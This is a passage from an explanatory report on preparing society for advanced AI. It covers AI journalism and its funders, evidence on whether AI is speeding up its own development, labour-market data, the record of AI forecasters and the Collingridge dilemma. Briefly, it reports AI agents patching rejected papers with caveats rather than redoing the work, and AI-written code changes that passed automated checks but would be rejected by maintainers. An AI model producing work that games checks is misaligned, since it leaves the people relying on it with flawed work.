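Newsrooms can explain what may come mostly by reporting forecasts carefully. An editor could require every story that includes a forecast to give the forecaster's definition of AGI, the predicted date, the probability and any financial interest the forecaster has in the answer. The newsroom could start recording these forecasts in a spreadsheet and check each one when its date arrives. This would be a modest version of the tracker that Forethought proposes.

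Investigations need time, documents and lawyers. One such investigation, by *NBC News* in autumn 2025, revealed that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. A newsroom can prepare by getting to know employees and officials before a scandal, giving them a safe way to send documents, and setting aside money in case a company sues. It could also keep its investigators separate from the reporters who rely on companies for interviews and early looks at products, since those reporters could lose that access.

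Crisis reporting seems to have received the least attention. In an attack like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, reporters would know even less than officials about who was responsible. If a leading newspaper wrongly blamed China, it could add to pressure for retaliation just when the government needed China's help. Editors can decide now what evidence they would require before naming an attacker and who may approve the headline. They need a way to publish if their systems fail. Because AI can imitate voices, they also need known telephone numbers for calling officials back.

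Newsrooms will still need people to verify videos, even with software that detects fakes. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 videos of an attack in one day, and 50 are fake. A program that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos would flag 45 of the fakes, miss the other five, and flag about 48 genuine videos. Slightly more than half of the flagged videos would be real, and they might include the most important evidence. Someone would still have to find the people who filmed them, compare the buildings with maps and check the weather.

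Journalists can also introduce fakes themselves. In March 2026 Emily Bell wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* about a European journalist who had apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations, including some attributed to Bell. An editor can catch this by checking quotations against a recording or with the person quoted. A newsroom that doesn't do this routinely is unlikely to manage it during an attack.

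Tarbell's priorities for its new grants include reporting on AI incidents. But rehearsing for an incident produces no story, so donors and editors who pay for a rehearsal have little to show for it.

### Who pays for reporting on AI

The *NBC News* story about OpenAI's legal threats led to a dispute over its funding. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article in Semafor, reports that OpenAI privately complained to NBC, frustrated less by the reporting than by who had paid for it. The story's author was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

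Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what fellows write, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and the owner of *The Verge* also told Semafor that fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. OpenAI declined to comment.

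Tani, Semafor's media editor, still had doubts. Fellows had produced scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But trust in the media was at a record low, and Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with an ideological view of the subject. Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

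OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, since readers deserved to know that a group in the story had helped fund the reporter's salary. But the funding had no bearing on whether the legal threats had happened.

Other critics think the money affects which stories reporters choose. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 16 fellows of 2025, up from seven the year before, and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have written about safety just as often. Its examples also include deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that encourage eating disorders and the energy used by data centres, which would interest reporters even if they had no concern about superintelligence.

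The disclosure at NBC named the Future of Life Institute, which by Manifund's count has given Tarbell $150,000, less than 1 percent of the roughly $26 million the centre has received since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given 89 percent. Tani notes that this foundation has ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which is arguably more important to tell readers of a critical story about OpenAI.

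OpenAI also funds news organisations. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports its latest commitment to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a programme for city newspapers and other local outlets.

| Funder | Recipient | Given or promised | Main purpose |
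|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center | $23.1 million since 2022 | Reporting on AI |
| Ten other donors | Tarbell Center | $2.9 million since 2022 | Reporting on AI |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $10 million, plus $8 million in credits, since 2023 | AI tools for local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute | $10 million in 2024 | AI projects at local news organisations |

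OpenAI (2026) adds that it is giving more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at two American journalism schools, and that it helped launch a journalism ethics programme at New York University in 2023. It has also paid for Axios to open in several cities, including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, told CJR that "you say yes" to such a deal if the price seems fair.

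The two kinds of funding create different risks. Tarbell's donors pay for people to write about AI, so their views could influence which subjects get attention. OpenAI mostly pays for technology and local news, so a newsroom might hesitate to offend a company that its budget depends on. OpenAI's money has not stopped every newsroom from covering it openly. Axios reported on the company's grants, mentioned the copyright lawsuits that newspapers had brought against it, and disclosed its own deal with OpenAI at the end of the article.

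In 2026 the argument shifted from ideology to commercial interests. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) linked groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's supporters. Two months later the US website ZeroHedge reported that a new opinion writer for the *New York Times* had received $50,000 from a residency run by Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owned shares in Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed the report in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), said those shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The *New York Times* had published the writer's article about Anthropic's employees on the day the company set the price of its shares, without mentioning the residency.

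Omidyar Network replied that its residents have full editorial independence, and there is no direct evidence that the network influenced the article. Tarbell had also funded the writer, but for an earlier story about data centres in which the writer disclosed the grant. A sentence disclosing the connection in the later article would have let readers judge it.

### Explaining what sources believe

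A source's hopes for the future can matter as much as a reporter's funding. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) accuses journalists of quoting people who warn about superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares of MIRI, without explaining the worldview behind the warnings. Torres calls this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. They include transhumanism, which favours using technology to alter human nature, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres belonged to this movement for ten years.

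Torres describes the movement's goal as a civilisation of digital "posthumans" spread across the universe. On this account, an "existential risk" is anything that would prevent such a civilisation, and a superintelligence "aligned" with the movement's values would probably end biological humanity. Torres lists seven questions that reporters should be able to answer, ideally from memory, before they write about the race to superintelligence or proposals to slow it.

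News media could define the terms their sources use. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, but most newspaper readers would think only of extinction. If a source believes humanity's potential includes replacing humans with digital minds, reporters should tell readers. They should also explain whose values a company has in mind when it promises an aligned AI.

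Torres's larger claims need checking like anyone else's. Torres says that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement, but a founder's beliefs do not determine what thousands of employees, investors and governments later do with the technology. A reporter also cannot refute a forecast by describing the forecaster's philosophy. The acronym groups people who want very different things, since MIRI opposes building superintelligence and the AI companies are trying to build it. Saying what a particular source believes would be more informative than using a label that many of its targets reject.

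Other critics share the complaint. Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, summarises an essay by the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, who thinks the media should be covering the ideology of AI executives instead of the dangers of AI. Downes calls the essay "overstated and even crude", but "not wrong". A newspaper can cover both, by asking what an executive wants from superintelligence and whether the company's AI agents can hack into a hospital.

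### Reporting without campaigning

Much of the reporting that would help society prepare for advanced AI doesn't have to take a side on policy. A reporter in a town at risk of flooding can find out which walls are weak, what repairs would cost and who ignored the engineers' warnings, without telling readers how to vote on the repairs. Similarly, a report showing that a regulator has nobody who can test a model is useful both to people who want to speed AI up and to people who want to stop it.

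Tarbell has sometimes described its purpose in terms closer to campaigning. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on an online forum for effective altruists, said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". This could mean explaining a bill so that more people take part in the debate, or building support for a bill that the donors like. In November 2026 the editor of *Transformer*, Tarbell's newsletter, called on the head of Nvidia to resign, according to 凤凰网. Newspapers publish such opinions too, but they usually keep them separate from their reporting. A small publication with one main donor has more trouble convincing readers that the two are separate.

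Disclosing funding is the easiest safeguard, and the disclosure should run with the story, because a note added after a complaint looks like an admission. Editors also need a rule for how far back to trace a reporter's funding. They could name whoever paid the reporter, any donor that provides more than a tenth of the payer's funds, and any smaller donor that appears in the story or owns part of a company in it. Under that rule, NBC would have named both Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute.

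It is harder to say whether disclosure makes readers more trusting or more suspicious. Tani gives no figure for the record low in trust, and trust in the media overall is a poor guide to whether people believe news about AI. A news organisation could find out by showing readers the same AI story with no disclosure, a short one, or a full account of the funding, and asking how much they believe it. It should disclose the funding even if trust falls, since readers may have good reason to be more careful.

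A firewall stops donors from ordering or altering stories, but it does not fully cover how fellows are selected and trained. Tarbell interviews applicants before newsrooms do, and it designs the three-month course. Editors from the host newsrooms could help choose the applicants and the lecturers, including some lecturers who think superintelligence is a distraction. They could also publish the terms of each placement, including who may end it and why.

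Varied funding would protect a reporter whose work offends one funder. Manifund lists 11 funders for the Tarbell Center, but one of them, Coefficient Giving, provides 89 percent of the money. In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because it objected to someone Manifund had hired. That was about 0.1 percent of its funding, and refusing money from Coefficient Giving would be far harder.

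Newsrooms can reduce this dependence by paying for their own AI reporters. Few can easily afford it, and *NBC News* announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom could still accept a fellow and agree to take over the salary after the first year if the work is good. It would then keep the reporter's expertise, and the reporter could cover Tarbell's donors without depending on their money.

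## Whether AI capability or institutional change sets the pace

Training a reporter to cover AI takes about a year, changing a university degree takes several years, and redesigning drug trials could take even longer. Whether these changes would come soon enough depends on what limits how fast AI changes society. This is the main factual disagreement between people who want to prepare for superintelligence and people who would focus on reforming institutions.

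Suppose AI becomes able to do most clerical work in 2029. If employers replace their clerks within a year, a government needs working unemployment benefits and retraining schemes before then. If employers take 15 years to reorganise, about 7 percent of today's clerical jobs disappear each year, some through retirement, and the government can find out which schemes help before most clerks need them. But the public would also wait 15 years for whatever benefits AI brings to offices, so the main task would become helping organisations adapt faster.

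Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, and base part of their research agenda on that expectation. The two groups disagree about how quickly these improvements will change life outside the AI companies. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is little help in predicting how soon a hospital, for example, will work differently.

### The break in OpenAI's training record

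In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. The result is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it about 47 percent.

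OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published these figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants companies to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

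This is the most striking evidence that capability is accelerating, but it covers only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in that time, so the flat part of OpenAI's curve understates earlier progress and makes the break look sharper than any change in overall ability.

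Broader measures support this reading. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output. The loss measurement could also be faulty. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

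If the break is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply those improvements to much more computing power than in earlier training runs. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is applying a backlog of improvements, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing.

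The timing of earlier accelerations also raises doubts about how much AI contributed to them. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on ECI, its index of capability, began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. Many people credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody credited them with OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

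Progress has not sped up on every kind of task. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, but none on the fourth, which is based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have more direct evidence of whether AI is helping to build its successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research in February and 26 percent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could distort the result if they misjudged who was leading a project.

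Even an accurate share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 percent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, a 50 percent share would double the speed and a 90 percent share would increase it tenfold. The true gain at 26 percent could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if Claude spends much of its time on experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

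Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. A month earlier, a researcher at METR had argued that individual researchers at Anthropic were probably working more than twice as fast. The reasoning, summarised in METR's *Notes*, was that staff were approving eight times as much code a day as before AI, which implies more than a twofold speedup under standard economic assumptions. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who writes programs twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them.

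Other figures are self-reported. METR (2026) cites estimates that productivity rose about fourfold and twofold, and warns that the reports behind them contain strong cautions. In the experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers expected to save time but lost it. METR also doubts that lines of code translate easily into research, since a team can write a lot of code without learning anything new.

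Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Because the test starts in the middle of a project, it doesn't cover deciding which problems are worth working on, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the job of its most senior staff.

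Google DeepMind has reported less acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

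The next month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two statements can both be true. If discoveries are getting harder to make, AI could be raising researchers' productivity just enough to keep progress steady. The steady index is therefore evidence against a runaway acceleration, but not against AI being useful. The company could measure AI's contribution by having some teams work without it for a few weeks and comparing results.

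### Two research papers by AI agents

The strongest evidence that humans still have an advantage is the test in which experts rejected papers written by AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the questions and could grade the agent's work.

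One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble the expected data. For each question, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, further money for chips, and internet access.

| Authors' verdict on the agent's paper | Personas | Data in tables |
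|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6, reject | 1 out of 6, strong reject |

The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about technical obstacles expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' opening ideas similar to their own.

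The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with those ideas. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

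Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused them. Still, two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The result also favours the view of STABL, whose three founders all helped write the study. The team published the reviews so that others could check them. They also collected predictions beforehand, and the predicted chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent.

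No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the test compares six days of an agent's work with months of a team's. It also used models from mid-2026, and both companies have since released better ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan repeat tests, which will show whether the agents' judgement improves along with their programming.

The result is also compatible with the acceleration at OpenAI. Pretraining loss is a single number that a computer can calculate, so an agent can try thousands of changes to the training process and keep those that lower it. Agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving numbers like this one. If most of it depends on improving such numbers, AI could speed up its own development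 long before it can write a good paper.

It might also become easier to train models for open-ended research. The automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, so companies could perhaps use such reviewers to teach models what good research looks like. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on this test.

Outside research, passing a test can also be easier than doing the job. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated checks. An office that relied on the test score would still need someone to review the AI's work.

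### Output and jobs so far

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through what people spend on it. Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money pays for imports, which do not count as American production. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, explains that people whose shares have risen feel richer and spend more.

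Neither effect requires anyone to do anything useful with AI. Both could disappear if investors lost confidence, even if the models kept improving. Productivity is the relevant measure of how fast organisations are changing, and Furman calls the signs of gains "debatable and not large".

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had begun to benefit from earlier investments. The argument relies on the J-curve, in which a new technology first costs more than it yields, while organisations train staff and rearrange their work, and pays off later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that some of the costs are already visible, as demand from AI has pushed up prices for the past two years and buyers of consumer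 electronics are now paying part of the increase.

Productivity also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so one good year cannot show that a take-off has begun. A small gain so far also does not settle whether AI capability or institutional change sets the pace. Kapoor and colleagues would expect a small gain because organisations are slow to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect the same because their accelerated decade begins only when AI reaches parity with human researchers, which it has not yet done.

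Employment data give an earlier view of how organisations respond. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no general loss of jobs to AI in the United States. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.

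The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and in those that rely on knowledge that people can learn from textbooks. Employment of older workers has grown in occupations where experience matters more.

The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, draws on payroll records for millions of workers, but it cannot show how much of the gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before many people used generative AI. Their estimates are also larger than those from national surveys.

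Studies disagree about whether AI is reducing youth hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain. In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was holding employers back.

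If AI did cause much of the American gap, some organisations have reacted within four years, far sooner than factories reorganised around electricity. They also made the easiest change available, since a manager can leave a vacancy unfilled without redesigning anything. A hospital that wants faster trials, by contrast, needs the agreement of regulators, doctors and patients. Harm to people starting their careers could therefore come well before most of the benefits, and a government that expected both to be slow would help too late.

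### What to look for by the end of 2028

Several of these measures should become more informative over the next two years.

| Measure | Would favour capability | Would favour institutions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster, and broader indexes speed up too | Flattens as the backlog of improvements runs out |
| Open-ended research by agents | Experts who don't know the author accept papers in several fields | Experts keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise |
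| Productivity | Grows unusually fast for several years in many industries | Stays near its normal rate although models improve |
| Young workers' employment | The gap widens faster and reaches experienced workers | The gap stays in entry-level hiring or closes |

The first answer could come soon. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR calculated, a model's loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in roughly four to six months. If gw is right about the backlog, it should take much longer. But a delay could also mean that OpenAI had slowed its training for safety, so to distinguish the two explanations, the company would need to publish how much computing power it used as well as the loss.

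A limit on pretraining would not necessarily hold back capability either. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also urges caution about relying on loss, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Other tests have problems too, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

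Comparing institutions would be more useful than calculating another national average. Drug developers in different countries can often use the same AI models while following different rules. If one country streamlines its trials and another does not, researchers could compare how similar drugs progress through both systems. If treatments reached patients sooner only in the country that changed its rules, that would be good evidence that institutions were setting the pace. If waiting times fell just as much in both, better AI would be the more likely reason, and it would be unclear what the reforms had added.

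## Whether obstacles can be foreseen and whether preparation has worked

A government that waited for a comparison like this would know much better which rules to change. But by then, drug companies and hospitals might have arranged their work around the old rules and be ready to defend them. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his claim that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". By the time people discover the harmful consequences, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that it is extremely difficult to control.

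Cars are a good example of the Collingridge dilemma. In 1908 nobody could easily have foreseen what leaded petrol and exhaust fumes would do to city air. Those effects are now well known, but whole suburbs depend on driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that controlling a technology late is partly a political problem, because a technology that spreads creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

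The dilemma applies to some preparations more than others. Drug trials already take years, and nobody has to predict anything about AI to know that. But what rights digital minds should have depends on facts about future systems that nobody knows yet. So Collingridge's argument is a much stronger objection to writing detailed laws on digital minds than to reforming drug trials.

### Building the capacity to respond

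David Guston of Arizona State University offers anticipatory governance as one way to live with the dilemma. His *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) describes it as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers. The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, which draws on Guston's work, stresses that anticipation means asking questions about several plausible futures rather than predicting one.

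A drug regulator could plan for three scenarios: twice as many applications, ten times as many, and the same number but for an unfamiliar kind of drug. It could ask patients which risks they would accept for faster access, and send statisticians to work with the teams that build AI models of the body. If the regulator then found that all three scenarios required more people who could assess simulations, it could hire them without deciding which scenario was most likely.

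Guston accepts that this approach may not fully solve the problem. An agency can hold workshops on the future for years and still be unable to act quickly. Institutions also have to decide how much capacity to pay for before they know whether they will need it.

### When acting early is worth the cost

Suppose an obstacle has a 10 percent chance of arriving and would cause society a loss of 1,000. Preparing early would remove 20 percent of that loss, while acting only once the obstacle is certain would remove 10 percent, because there would be less time. Either response costs c.

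value of acting early = 0.1 × 200 − c = 20 − c

value of waiting = 0.1 × (100 − c) = 10 − 0.1c

People who act early always lose c, while people who wait lose it only in the one case in ten when the obstacle arrives. Acting early is better when 20 − c is greater than 10 − 0.1c, or when c is below about 11.

| Cost of the response | Value of acting early | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
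| 5 | 15 | 9.5 | Act early |
| 15 | 5 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 25 | −5 | 7.5 | Wait |

If early preparation costs 15, it is worth more than it costs, but waiting is worth even more. Advocates of a project therefore need to show both that its expected benefits exceed its costs and that doing it later would be worse.

In their comparison with home insurance, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that late action is useless. In that case, acting early is worthwhile at any cost below 20. Supporters of deferral expect more capable AI to make late action at least as good as early action, and if they are right, waiting is better at any cost. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a late response could achieve, which will differ between, say, a space treaty and a hospital's computer security.

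The result also depends on how likely the obstacle is. If the response costs 15, acting early is better when that probability is above about 13 percent. Two people who put it at 10 and 20 percent should therefore make different choices, even if they agree on everything else.

Governments can often prepare partially, which is cheaper than preparing fully. Suppose a government spends 2 on a draft plan and a list of people to call, then spends the other 15 only if the obstacle arrives. If the plan makes the late response as effective as an early one, this is worth 0.1 × (200 − 15) − 2, or 16.5, compared with 5 for acting early and 8.5 for waiting. A plan will rarely work that well, but it breaks even with waiting if it raises the share of the loss removed from 10 percent to 12. This is a good argument for the draft rules and crisis plans that universities and independent research labs can produce,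 provided someone keeps them up to date.

### How well people have forecast AI

An institution needs a probability to use a calculation like this, but forecasters have often been wrong about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and developments that might affect those threats. Some participants were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with events for the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes.

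On three standard tests of language models, AI scored much higher than most participants had expected. It also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
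| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If preparing early for an obstacle was worthwhile whenever its chance of occurring exceeded 13 percent, someone using the experts' average forecast would have prepared, while someone using the superforecasters' average would have waited. Neither average would have prompted preparation for the Olympiad result, which both groups thought very unlikely.

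All four misses were in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to be wrong on every question.

Forecasts can also overestimate how soon AI will replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists. Training new ones takes many years, and better software in 2026 could not have quickly made up for the shortage.

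Forecasters in the tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes for experts and 320,000 for superforecasters. Like faster drug trials, these technologies need equipment, money and permits, so progress in the laboratory is not enough. A few examples cannot establish a general rule, but they are a reason to plan separately for AI's capabilities arriving early and its benefits arriving late.

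Choosing better forecasters would be of limited help. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so a university that wants a forecast should ask many people and take the median. It should also compare that forecast with a simple extrapolation from past results, which the participants' median did not clearly beat. Simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. These methods would do badly if self-improving AI broke the trend.

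Participants who forecast the near future well had no consistent view of long-term risks such as human extinction. An institution therefore cannot settle the argument about superintelligence by adopting the views of whoever was right about the Olympiad.

### The genome project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is probably the closest precedent for paying academics to study a technology's effects in advance. James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that part of the project's budget would go to research on its social consequences. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH share began at 3 percent and rose to 5 percent in 1991. Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993. The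 Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, spent 3 percent of its own genome budget on such research.

The NIH programme's annual funds grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub (2024), an online resource for the field. By late 1999 the two agencies had together spent about $76 million. The money paid for research, conferences and, later, the training of young scholars. Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme began there was "virtually no literature" on how to think about a new technology's social effects, apart from narrow technical assessments and some sociology.

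The programme's early lists of topics are good evidence that people can foresee at least some obstacles. In 1990 the NIH asked researchers to study, among other things, fairness in insurance and employment. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on people's genes. The 1990 list also included intellectual property. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot patent naturally occurring genes, and the evidence in the case included a government advisory report that drew on the programme's research.

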